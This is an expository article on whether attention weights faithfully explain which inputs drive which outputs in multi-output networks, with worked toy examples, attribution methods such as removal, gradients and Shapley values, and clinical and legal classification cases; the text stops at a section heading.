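# Attention weights as explanations of which inputs drive which outputs in multi-output networks

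## Networks with several inputs and outputs, and what an attention weight is

A multi-output network is a neural network that makes several predictions in one forward pass, which is one run of the data through its layers. *CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2026) describes a typical example from intensive care, a forecasting network called Cross-Variable Temporal Attention. It takes in a patient's recent laboratory results and vital signs and forecasts all of those variables together. On Physionet, a benchmark of intensive-care records, the network takes in 37 variables and forecasts each of them.

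Someone who uses such a network will also want to know which measurements drove a high lactate forecast, and whether the same ones drove the creatinine forecast. The network's attention layers multiply each item they receive by an attention weight, a number between zero and one, and then add up the results. Joshi and Hauskrecht list these weights for two cases. For a high lactate forecast, the largest weights were on bicarbonate (0.22), lactate itself (0.17) and respiratory rate (0.11). For a high creatinine forecast, creatinine itself had a weight of 0.84 and no other variable had more than 0.04. Arranged in a table with one row per input and one column per output, such weights seem to show which inputs drove each forecast.

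*TFT-multi* (He and Chiang, 2024) forecasts five vital signs in one run but reports a single ranking of inputs for all five. Pressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, rank first with 0.192. He and Chiang find this reasonable because pressors act on blood pressure, but the ranking cannot show whether the drugs also mattered for the temperature forecast. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) separate the outputs in *OmniTFT*, with a heat map of 20 features against eight forecast targets, but they warn that the weights indicate "observation priority, not causal importance".

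### Input groups, shared body and output heads

Before asking which input mattered, one has to decide what counts as one input. An input group is a set of features or tokens that an explanation treats as one unit. In a document, a group might be a word, a sentence or a section. CVTA keeps five numbers for each variable: the latest value, a flag for whether any measurement exists, the time since the last measurement, the slope between the last two measurements, and a flag for whether there is a slope. A clinician who asks about bicarbonate means all five together, so they form one input group. Whoever builds the explanation chooses the groups, and the attention layer may not use the same ones. CVTA computes one set of weights over latest values and another over slopes, so bicarbonate has two weights for each forecast. Anyone making a table with a single row for bicarbonate has to combine them.

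Between the inputs and the outputs, the most common design has a shared body followed by separate output heads:

$$h = g(X), \qquad \hat{y}_t = f_t(h)$$

Here $X$ is the whole input, $g$ is the shared body (often called the trunk), $h$ is the vector it computes, and $f_t$ is the output head that turns $h$ into prediction $t$. *On Predicting Sociodemographics from Mobility Signals* (2025) uses this design, with three shared layers feeding four heads, to predict age, gender, income and number of children from data on how people travel. The design is known as hard parameter sharing. *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) traces it to work by Caruana in 1993, and *Multi-Task Learning for Sparsely-Labeled Time Series* (2026) still calls it the most widespread. Hard parameter sharing saves memory, but the tasks may interfere with one another in the shared body.

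The design also limits what attention weights can show. *ATE-SG* (2023) describes each branch as decoding the trunk's result independently of the other branches. If the only attention layer is in the trunk and every head receives the same $h$, all the outputs share one set of attention weights. The income head may rely on entries of $h$ that the age head ignores, but the weights don't reflect that difference because it arises after the attention layer. CVTA avoids this problem by giving each variable its own query, a term the next few paragraphs explain, so the forecasts differ even though all 37 variables share the same final projection.

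The word "head" is ambiguous here. An output head produces one particular prediction. An attention head is one of several attention computations that run in parallel inside a layer, each with its own weights. The Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, has eight attention heads in each attention layer. Changing eight to four would not change the number of predictions, and adding a forty-first forecast to a network means adding an output head but no attention head. Vaswani and colleagues use "multi-head" for attention, while *Multi-Task Learning for Sparsely-Labeled Time Series* uses "multihead" for a network with several output heads.

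### How a layer computes its weights

An attention layer takes a list of items, each of them a vector, and returns a weighted average. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, give a general recipe that covers most variants. Call the items $f_1, \dots, f_n$. Two learned matrices turn every item into a key and a value:

$$k_j = W_K f_j, \qquad v_j = W_V f_j$$

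The key serves only to score the item, and the value is what the layer passes on. A further vector, the query $q$, belongs to the place where the result will go, such as the next word of a translation or one of the forecasts. In the version that Vaswani and colleagues use, the layer takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer adds up the values in those proportions:

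$$e_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_{l} \exp(e_l)}, \qquad c = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

The division keeps the scores in a workable range. If the entries of $q$ and $k_j$ are independent with mean zero and variance one, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so long vectors give large scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish and training makes little progress. With many queries at once, stacked as the rows of a matrix $Q$, the whole computation fits on one line:

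$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Each row of the softmax matrix holds the weights for one query.

In this invented example, a layer helps forecast blood pressure from three items: heart rate, a drug dose and temperature. The query is $(2, 0, 1, 1)$ and the keys are $(1, 0, 1, 1)$, $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0, 0)$, so the dot products are 4, 2 and 0. Each key has four entries, so the layer divides the dot products by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ to get scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives the weights. For simplicity, each value is a single number.

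| Item | Weight | Value | Weight × value | Change in the result if the item goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.067 | +0.369 |
| Drug dose | 0.245 | 2.0 | 0.489 | −0.555 |
| Temperature | 0.090 | −3.0 | −0.270 | +0.325 |

The layer's result is the sum of the fourth column, 0.286. Heart rate has two thirds of the weight but supplies the smallest part of that sum, because its value is close to zero. The last column comes from deleting an item and letting the softmax divide the weight between the other two. Without heart rate, the drug dose's weight rises to 0.731 and temperature's to 0.269, and the result becomes 0.655. Heart rate added only 0.067 to the sum, but including it lowered the result by 0.369 because it took weight from the other two items. Deleting the drug dose, which has a quarter of the weight, changes the result the most.

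### A multiplier and not a measured effect

The weight in this example is exact, since it is the number the layer multiplies by in the forward pass. But the last column came from changing the input and running the computation again, and the weights alone do not provide that result. Softmax weights are never negative, so they cannot show whether an item pushed the result up or down. They are also relative, so an item's weight can fall because another item's score rose, even if the item itself did not change. In a real network, the values are long vectors, which later layers and the output head transform again before producing a forecast.

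An attention weight in CVTA can mean something very different from what a user takes it to mean. Joshi and Hauskrecht build the keys from the time since each measurement and from the flags, and use the measured numbers only in the values. After training, the queries are the same for every patient. The weight of 0.22 on bicarbonate would therefore have been 0.22 at any bicarbonate level, provided the timing of the measurements was the same. The level affects the forecast only through the values.

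Part of each CVTA forecast also bypasses the attention layers, because the network adds their output to the last observed value. In the lactate case, the last value was 16.96 mmol/L and the forecast was 21.33, so the attention layers contributed 4.37. In the creatinine case, 8.89 of the forecast 9.34 mg/dL came from the last measurement. The weight of 0.84 on creatinine therefore describes only how the network computed the remaining 0.45. Creatinine surely drove that forecast, but mostly through its last measurement, which the network adds without an attention weight.

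### Where the explanatory reading came from

The habit of reading weights as explanations began in machine translation, where it looked natural. Earlier neural translation systems squeezed the source sentence into one vector of fixed length and produced the translation from that. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector was a bottleneck. They gave the decoder, the part that generates the translation, a new weighted sum for each word:

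$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the encoder's vector for source position $j$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is its softmax weight for output word $i$. A small feed-forward network computed the score behind each weight from $h_j$ and the decoder's current state, whereas later designs use a dot product. Every output word had its own weights over the input words. The decoder produced its words one at a time rather than in a single pass, but the weights form the same kind of table that a clinician would like for forecasts.

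Bahdanau and colleagues drew these grids for English sentences and their French translations. Most of the large weights lay along the diagonal, linking each French word to the English word in the same position. Where French reverses the English word order, the weights followed the reversal. In the translation of "European Economic Area", "zone" aligned with "Area", and the next two French words aligned with "Economic" and then "European". When "the man" was translated as "l'homme", the weights for the article covered both English words, which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun that follows. Bahdanau and colleagues took such a grid to show which source positions "were considered more important" for each translated word.

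Attention weights were easier to check in translation because statistical translation already had a standard notion of word alignment, the matching of each translated word to the source word it renders. A reader could compare the grid of weights with an answer that existed independently of the network, which a lactate forecast doesn't have. Even in translation the match was loose, partly because of the network's design. The encoder ran over the sentence in both directions, so $h_j$ carried information about the whole sentence, with an emphasis on the words around position $j$, and a weight on $h_j$ was never a weight on one word alone. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compared attention with the output of a conventional alignment tool and found that the two can disagree. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) found that attention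 also takes in context words that affect the translation without being its source. A departure from alignment may therefore reflect useful work by the layer, which counts in favour of the weights but against reading them as alignments.

By then the habit of reading attention weights as explanations had spread. *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015) applied attention to image captions and presented the weights as a way to visualise what the model "sees". Vaswani and colleagues mentioned more interpretable models as a possible side benefit of their design. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) attributes the appeal to attention weights forming an explicit map from token to token, whereas the internal states of recurrent networks are opaque. The survey by Brauwers and Frasincar uses the strongest wording, calling each weight "a direct indication of how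 important" a feature vector is relative to the others. If importance means effect on the result, the drug dose in the table above is a counterexample.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Two standards for judging an explanation are easy to confuse. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. Faithfulness is how well it matches what the model's output depends on, or how accurately it reflects the model's "true reasoning process", as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) put it in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge acts on reasons the model never used, which they suggest may be the worst case.

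They also hold that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Joshi and Hauskrecht explain bicarbonate's CVTA weight in the lactate forecast by acid–base balance, and respiratory rate's by the way breathing compensates for acidity. This agreement with physiology is evidence only of plausibility. A strange weight does not count against faithfulness either. On MIMIC-III, a set of hospital records, Joshi and Hauskrecht found a less expected link between albumin and PTT, a clotting test, and suggested limited data or unobserved confounding as the cause. A network that learned from limited data may well depend on a link that no physician would draw, and a faithful table would then have to show that link.

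Jacovi and Goldberg treat an attention heat map as a claim that some parts of the input matter more than others, which needs testing. They don't expect any explanation to pass every test, because an explanation simplifies the model and someone will always find an input on which the two differ. They therefore propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task and kind of input.

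Researchers have disputed whether attention weights explain a model's outputs since 2019, when Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation* and Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the answer depends on the definition of explanation. The dispute continues in 2026. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) discusses Transformers under the heading "Attention Is Not Enough", while Joshi and Hauskrecht call their attention weights faithful based on their own test. Mondal and Jagtap (2026) note in *In Transformer We Trust?* that attention weights are still widely used for debugging and analysis.

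## Deciding what it means for an input to drive an output

"Bicarbonate drives the lactate forecast" could mean that the forecast would change without the bicarbonate measurement, that a slightly higher bicarbonate would change it, that bicarbonate accounts for some share of it, or that bicarbonate makes it more accurate. Some of these can be true and others false for the same network and patient. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six explanation methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Judging whether attention weights are right therefore requires first choosing which meaning of "drives" to test.

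All of these meanings concern the network. Changing the bicarbonate value in the record shows how the lactate forecast depends on that value, which may differ from how changing the bicarbonate in the patient's blood would affect lactate.

### A toy network with two outputs

An invented network small enough to work out by hand has three inputs, $x = (2, 1, 10)$, and two outputs. For output $j$, the attention layer multiplies input $i$ by a weight $a_{ij}$ and the output head multiplies the result by a coefficient $b_{ij}$:

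$$\hat{y}_j = \sum_i a_{ij}\, b_{ij}\, x_i$$

The weights for each output sum to one and do not depend on the values in $x$. Similarly, CVTA's weights depend on when measurements are taken, not on their values.

| Input | Value | Weight, output 1 | Coefficient | Contribution | Weight, output 2 | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.1 | 5 | 1.0 |
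| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.1 | −5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.1 | 3 | 3.00 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Output | | | | 3.54 | | | 0.9 |

For output 1, ranking the inputs by contribution gives the reverse of ranking them by weight. For output 2, input 3 has 80% of the weight but the smallest contribution in absolute size.

### Removal, and what replaces the input

The most direct definition of influence is the difference between the output with an input group and the output without it. Write $F_j(x)$ for output $j$ and $x_{-i}$ for the input after the removal of group $i$:

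$$I_{ij} = F_j(x) - F_j(x_{-i})$$

A positive number means that the group raised the output. (The blood-pressure table above listed the change after deletion, which has the opposite sign.)

The formula does not specify how to remove an input from a network that requires all its inputs. Suppose we remove input 3 from output 2 by deleting its term and leaving the other weights unchanged. The output falls from 0.9 to 0.5, so the influence is 0.4, the same as the contribution. Now suppose the softmax redistributes the freed weight, so that inputs 1 and 2 have weights of 0.5 each. The output becomes $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 5 = 2.5$ and the influence is −1.6, so under this rule input 3 lowers the output instead of raising it.

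A little algebra explains the change of sign. With renormalised weights, the influence is

$$I_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - a_{ij}}\,\bigl(b_{ij} x_i - \hat{y}_j\bigr)$$

The output is a weighted average of the terms $b_{ij}x_i$, so removing a term below the average raises the output. Input 3's term, for example, is 0.5, below the output of 0.9. The fraction in front also increases the influence of heavily weighted inputs. For output 1, renormalised removal gives influences of −7.79, −0.39 and 2.94. Input 1 has the largest influence in magnitude and the largest weight, although its contribution is the smallest.

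Freezing the weights measures how much of the output comes through an input, but the remaining weights then sum to only 0.2, whereas softmax weights always sum to 1. Renormalising shows what the network would have computed without the input, provided it masks absent inputs before the softmax. The two rules can give effects with opposite signs, so "the effect of removing input 3" is ambiguous unless the rule is stated.

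Many methods keep the input in place and change its value. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods by three choices: how the method removes features, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarises the results. The first choice has more than ten variants. The simplest replaces the feature with a fixed number, often zero. In the toy network, setting input 3 to zero is the same as deleting it with frozen weights. But zero may be an extreme value for a real measurement, such as a body temperature in degrees Celsius, and comparing against it is then not useful.

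The mean is a common alternative. If the three inputs average 1, 3 and 9 in the training data, replacing each in turn by its mean gives influences on output 1 of 0.07, −0.80 and 0.30. Input 2 had a contribution of +0.4, but its influence is now negative because its value of 1 is below average and the network multiplies it by a positive number. Using the mean measures influence relative to a typical patient rather than an input of zero.

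A method can also draw replacement values from data and average the resulting outputs. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) distinguishes two versions. Drawing from the marginal distribution ignores the patient's other inputs and may create implausible records. Drawing from the conditional distribution keeps the replacement consistent with the other inputs but takes more computation. For a linear output like those in the toy network, the marginal version gives the same answer as replacing the input with its mean, but for curved functions the two differ.

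If a network has seen missing data in training, an analyst can also remove an input by marking it as missing. Covert and colleagues point out that such a network can learn to treat a placeholder as "missing" rather than as an actual zero. CVTA has a flag for whether a measurement exists, so an analyst could remove bicarbonate by switching the flag off. This would show the influence of having the measurement at all, which is close to what a clinician would ask when deciding whether to order the test.

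### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient measures the effect of a very small change:

$$G_{ij} = \frac{\partial F_j(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In the toy network this is $a_{ij}b_{ij}$, which gives 0.07, 0.4 and 0.3 for output 1. Input 2 is now highest, so weights, contributions and gradients each rank a different input first. A group of several numbers has several gradients, which the analyst has to combine, for example by taking the length of the gradient vector.

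If the weights depend on the inputs, as in most attention layers, the gradient has a second part. Raising the attention score of input $i$ by a small amount changes output $j$ by $a_{ij}(b_{ij}x_i - \hat{y}_j)$ per unit of score. For input 3 and output 2 this is $0.8 \times (0.5 - 0.9) = -0.32$, while the direct part of the gradient is only 0.04. If each unit increase in input 3 raised that input's score by more than 0.125, the total gradient would be negative, and an analyst who differentiated only through the values would miss the negative sign.

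Gradients also fail where a function is flat. Suppose the head of output 1 has a ceiling of 3. The uncapped output is 3.54, so small changes have no effect and all three gradients are zero, although the output would be zero if all the inputs were. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to deal with this problem. The method starts from a baseline input $x'$, moves in a straight line to the actual input, and adds up the gradients on the way:

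$$\mathrm{IG}_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_j\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores sum to $F_j(x) - F_j(x')$, a property called completeness, and a group's score is the sum of its members' scores. With a baseline of zero, output 1 rises steadily until it reaches the ceiling about 85% of the way along the line, so each input receives about 85% of its contribution, and the three scores sum to 3.

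### Shapley values over input groups

The removal of one group at a time can miss inputs that stand in for one another. With the ceiling in place, removing input 1 leaves an uncapped sum of 3.40 and removing input 2 leaves 3.14, so the output stays at 3 in both cases and both influences are zero. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, considers removals in every combination. If $N$ is the set of $d$ input groups and $v_j(S)$ is output $j$ when only the groups in $S$ are present, then

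$$\phi_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v_j(S \cup \{i\}) - v_j(S)\bigr]$$

This is the average change in the output when group $i$ joins, over all orders in which the groups could join. The four methods give these results for output 1 with its ceiling, using zero for missing inputs and frozen weights:

| Method | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Sum |
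|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removal, one at a time | 0 | 0 | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.12 | 0.34 | 2.54 | 3.00 |
| Shapley value | 0.07 | 0.20 | 2.73 | 3.00 |

Two methods that both satisfy completeness can disagree sharply. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to the first input, because it is the smaller one at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the inputs. The Shapley value assigns half to each input, because raising either one alone leaves the output at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result "somewhat subjective", and it is hard to think of an experiment on the network that could settle it.

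Shapley values also depend on the removal rule. With frozen weights, the Shapley values for output 2 equal the contributions of 1.0, −0.5 and 0.4. With renormalised weights, and an output of zero when no input is present, they are 5.10, −3.24 and −0.96. Both sets sum to 0.9, so completeness cannot be used to choose between the rules.

### Reduction in prediction error

An input can move an output a long way in the wrong direction. To find out whether it helps, one compares the errors with and without it:

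$$E_{ij} = \ell\bigl(y_j, F_j(x_{-i})\bigr) - \ell\bigl(y_j, F_j(x)\bigr)$$

Here $y_j$ is the true value and $\ell$ is a loss such as squared error. If the true value of output 2 is 0.5, the network's error is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. Removing input 3 with frozen weights gives 0.5, which lowers the error to 0. The reduction in error from including the input is therefore −0.16, meaning the forecast was better without it. The definition requires known outcomes, so it is more useful for auditing a network than for explaining a forecast of a future outcome. Designers can also use it as a training target for the attention weights.

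Error reduction averaged over a dataset can describe how much information the data hold rather than how one network works. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines a variable's marginal importance as the gain from using it alone instead of predicting a constant, and its conditional importance as the gain from adding it to all the others. Both definitions refer to the best possible predictor for each set of variables, so researchers often train a separate model without the variable. The result is then little evidence of how the original network used that variable.

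### What each definition costs

One run of a multi-output network produces all its outputs, so removing an input fills a whole row of the input-by-output table, while ordinary backpropagation starts from a single output and fills a column. For a network of CVTA's size, with 37 input groups and 37 outputs, one patient's table requires roughly the following computation.

| Definition | Question | Cost |
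|---|---|---|
| Removal | What if this group were absent or had another value? | 38 forward runs with one replacement value |
| Gradient | What would a slight change do? | 37 backward passes |
| Integrated gradients | How does the change from a baseline divide among the inputs? | 740 to 11,100 gradient calls |
| Shapley value | What does the group add on average, over all orders? | About 137 billion forward runs if exact |
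| Error reduction | Does the group make the forecast more accurate? | 38 forward runs and the true outcomes, or 37 retrained networks |

The third row uses the 20 to 300 steps that Sundararajan and colleagues give for a single output. The Shapley figure is $2^{37}$, but in practice analysts sample random orders, each of which takes about 37 runs. Drawing replacements from data multiplies the number of runs by the number of draws. Reading the attention weights takes almost no computation beyond the forecast, which explains much of their appeal.

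### Comparing one output with another

Influences on different outputs usually come in different units. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction*, trained a network on blood and clinical measurements from 15,931 people to predict age, a metabolic risk score called MetSCORE, and sex. An influence of 0.1 is about five weeks on the age output, but on MetSCORE it is close to the network's typical error of 0.11. Dividing each column by the standard deviation of its output makes the columns comparable. The paper's accuracy figures imply standard deviations of about 13.5 years for age and 0.26 points for MetSCORE, so 0.1 is less than a hundredth of a standard deviation for age and nearly four tenths for MetSCORE.

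Attention weights sum to one for every output, but this does not put them on a common scale across outputs, because a softmax distributes a total of one even for an output that hardly responds to any input. In the toy network, input 3 has a weight of 0.1 for output 1 and 0.8 for output 2, but it contributes 3.0 to output 1 and 0.4 to output 2. If the standard deviation is 10 for output 1 and 0.1 for output 2, those contributions are 0.3 and 4 standard deviations, and the order reverses again. The weights measure neither the size of the contributions nor the variability of the outputs.

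Producing a single ranking for all outputs, like the one He and Chiang report for five vital signs, also requires deciding how to combine the columns. Biccari and colleagues proved that any method satisfying the four standard Shapley rules must treat each output separately. The rules require the scores to add up to the prediction, interchangeable inputs to receive equal scores, inputs without effect to receive zero, and the scores for a sum of two models to be the sums of their scores. Someone can still average the columns, but choosing the weights involves judging which outputs matter.

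"Input $i$ drives output $j$" is also a different claim from "input $i$ drives $j$ more than $k$". The second claim matters when outputs compete, as when a network chooses one of several diagnoses. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) therefore attributes the margin between two classes, which is the difference between their raw scores before the softmax. All the definitions above except error reduction are linear in the output, so the influence on a margin is $I_{ij} - I_{ik}$. If the toy outputs were scores for two diagnoses, the inputs' contributions to the margin of the first over the second would be −0.86, 0.9 and 2.6. Input 1 raises the first score by 0.14 but the second by 1.0, so it reduces the margin.

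With more than two classes, the comparison needs weights. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated tests of a method by Wang and Wang that subtracts the explanations of the other classes, each in proportion to its softmax probability among them:

$$\phi_{ij} - \sum_{k \neq j} \alpha_k\, \phi_{ik}, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{\exp \hat{y}_k}{\sum_{l \neq j} \exp \hat{y}_l}$$

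For most gradient-based methods, this is equivalent, up to scale, to explaining the softmax probability instead of the raw score. In one test, Eriksson and colleagues took bird photographs and blurred everything except the regions that an explanation marked as favouring the second most likely species. That species' share of the top two species' combined probability rose from 0.29 to 0.46 with regions from the ordinary explanation of the raw score, and to 0.76 with regions from the contrastive one. The ordinary regions had largely supported both species. The softmax provides this contrast automatically, but separate yes-or-no probabilities for each output, which are common in medical coding, do not. Raising one code's score doesn't lower the probabilities of the others, so the analyst has to subtract explicitly.

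An input may also affect an output only through another output. Suppose the toy network has a third output, an alarm score equal to twice output 2. Removing input 1 with frozen weights lowers output 2 by 1.0 and the alarm score by 2.0. If the analyst holds output 2 at 0.9 during the removal, the alarm score does not change. Input 1's total influence on the alarm score is 2.0 and its direct influence is zero, and both are correct. A table of attention weights might show neither, since the alarm's head attends to no input. In Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio's translation network, a source word could similarly affect a later word of the translation through an earlier one.

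Outputs can also affect one another during training, and removing anything from the finished network won't reveal this. Biccari and colleagues compared their joint network with three networks trained separately. The rank correlations between the Shapley-based importance scores were 0.95 for age, 0.90 for MetSCORE and 0.86 for sex, so joint training changed the importance ranking of the inputs only modestly in that case.

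### Correlated inputs

Laboratory values tend to move together, and correlation affects each definition differently. Add to the toy network an input 4 that always equals input 3, and let both have an average of zero and be independent of the other inputs. Split the old weight of 0.1 on output 1 into 0.05 for each. Three networks with different head coefficients for the pair now make identical predictions on all real data:

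| Scores for inputs 3 and 4 | Coefficients 3 and 3 | Coefficients 6 and 0 | Coefficients 12 and −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.05 |
| Gradient | 0.15, 0.15 | 0.3, 0 | 0.6, −0.3 |
| Removal, zero or marginal replacement | 1.5, 1.5 | 3, 0 | 6, −3 |
| Removal, conditional replacement | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley value, conditional replacement | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
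| Removal of both inputs together, zero replacement | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values with zero replacement match the third row because these networks are linear. Conditional removal hides the influence completely, since input 3 can be inferred from input 4. Error reduction with retraining also hides it, because either input alone predicts well but neither improves the prediction once the other is known.

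Researchers disagree about whether to use marginal or conditional replacement. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend marginal replacement for almost all uses, because conditional replacement confuses association with causation. In the middle network, conditional Shapley values give half the credit to an input whose coefficient is zero. Aas, Jullum and Løland object that marginal replacement evaluates the model on inputs that never occur, such as a record where input 3 is 0 and input 4 is 10. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) treats the two as answers to different questions and notes that recent releases of widely used software default to the marginal version. Marginal replacement better suits a table meant to describe what a particular network computes, though its numbers depend partly on how the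 network behaves on impossible records.

Correlated features remain a problem even when importance is averaged over the orders in which features are added. In simulations with pairs of correlated features, *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) found that Shapley values and most variants of leave-one-out error reduction underestimated the importance of the pair. This conclusion assumes that each feature should get credit for information it shares with the other, which a reader interested only in unique information would dispute.

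Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved more generally that when two inputs are collinear, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete, meaning that it always places one input above the other. Some equally good models rely more on the first input and others on the second, so a faithful and complete ranking must change from model to model. Importance rankings were unstable under retraining in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed, and the order of a collinear pair can reverse half the time. They recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 trained models and reporting ties, but the result describes the set of models rather than any single one. For someone auditing one deployed network, a change of ranking after retraining may reflect a real difference between the old network and the new one.

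The last row of the table suggests an easier remedy, which is to treat inputs 3 and 4 as one group. Removing the group gives 3 for all three networks, and this requires no records in which the two inputs differ. But the table then no longer shows which of the two inputs the network used.

### What to report with the table

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* ends with a ten-item checklist for studies that report such scores. Seven of the items specify the question and the method. For the renormalised removal of inputs from output 2, these seven could read as follows.

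| Item | Entry for the toy network |
|---|---|
| Model and scalar output | Output 2, raw value, at $x = (2, 1, 10)$ |
| Features, grouping and display | Three single-number inputs, signed scores, no rescaling |
| Baseline | None, because the item is deleted |
| Meaning of absence | Deletion before the softmax, with the remaining weights renormalised |
| Path or combinations | One input at a time, with all the others present |
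| Properties satisfied or not | Not complete: the influences are 1.01, −0.66 and −1.60, which sum to −1.24 and not 0.9 |
| Approximation | Exact, without sampling |

The checklist's other three items concern evidence. The first is at least one randomisation check, which tests whether the explanation changes after someone replaces the model's parameters with random ones or trains the model on shuffled labels. The second is one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the third is a list of known failures that may apply. In the survey's worked example of a credit-risk model, the third item is a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71.

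The checklist assumes a single scalar output. An input-by-output table needs the checklist's first item specified for each output. It also needs to state what scale makes scores comparable across outputs, whether each score is absolute or relative to another output, and whether it includes influence that passes through other outputs. Attention weights presented as measures of influence need the same information. The hardest part to specify is what it means for an input to be absent, because reading an attention weight doesn't involve removing any input.

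## Giving each output its own attention weights

An input-by-output table needs a separate column of attention weights for each output, which a network with one shared set of weights cannot provide. In *Extreme Multi-Label Legal Text Classification*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with networks trained to assign 4,271 subject labels to European Union laws. The heat map from a network with shared weights has a single colour, so a reader cannot tell which predicted label a highlighted word supported. When each label has its own weights, the heat map can show each label in a different colour.

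### How shared weights can hide an input

Shared weights can also harm the predictions. In *Paying Per-label Attention for Multi-label Extraction from Radiology Reports*, Schrempf, Watson and colleagues (2020) trained networks to mark 31 findings and diagnoses in sentences from head-scan reports as positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. In one sentence, the radiologist attributes a patient's asymmetric ventricles to either a congenital cause or a haemorrhage. A network with a single attention vector gave large weights to both "congenital" and "haemorrhage", yet predicted "not mentioned" for both labels. A network with one attention vector per label gave each word a large weight for its own label and predicted both labels correctly. Schrempf and colleagues attribute the errors to the single vector, which they say mixes the features of all labels.

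An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the attention layer receives the vector (2, 0) for "congenital", (0, 2) for "haemorrhage" and (0, 0) for filler words. The congenital head predicts its label when the first entry of the layer's result exceeds 1.25, and the haemorrhage head does the same with the second entry. A shared attention vector of (1, 1) gives both keywords a score of 2. With separate vectors of (1, 0) for the congenital label and (0, 1) for the haemorrhage label, each keyword scores 2 only for its own label.

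| Three-word sentence | Shared: weight on "congenital" | Shared: first entry | Separate: weight on "congenital" | Separate: first entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Congenital" and two filler words | 0.79 | 1.57 | 0.79 | 1.57 |
| "Congenital", "haemorrhage" and one filler word | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 1.57 |

With shared weights, the second keyword reduces the weight on the first and pushes the first keyword's entry below the threshold. The same happens to the haemorrhage label, so the network misses both labels even though its weights pick out both words. A lower threshold would fix this case, but the same problem would occur in sentences with three findings.

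In Schrempf and colleagues' experiments, separate attention vectors raised a recurrent network's micro-averaged F1 across all labels from 0.863 to 0.921. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false labels, and micro-averaging pools all the decisions. The macro-averaged score, which counts rare labels as much as common ones, rose from 0.522 to 0.708. They had too few reports for a separate test set, so these scores come from the data they used for tuning. Chalkidis and colleagues found a much smaller gain on European laws, where their recurrent network scored 0.689 with shared weights and 0.698 with separate ones. For that task, the separate heat maps are a better reason to use separate weights than the gain in accuracy.

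### A learned vector for each label

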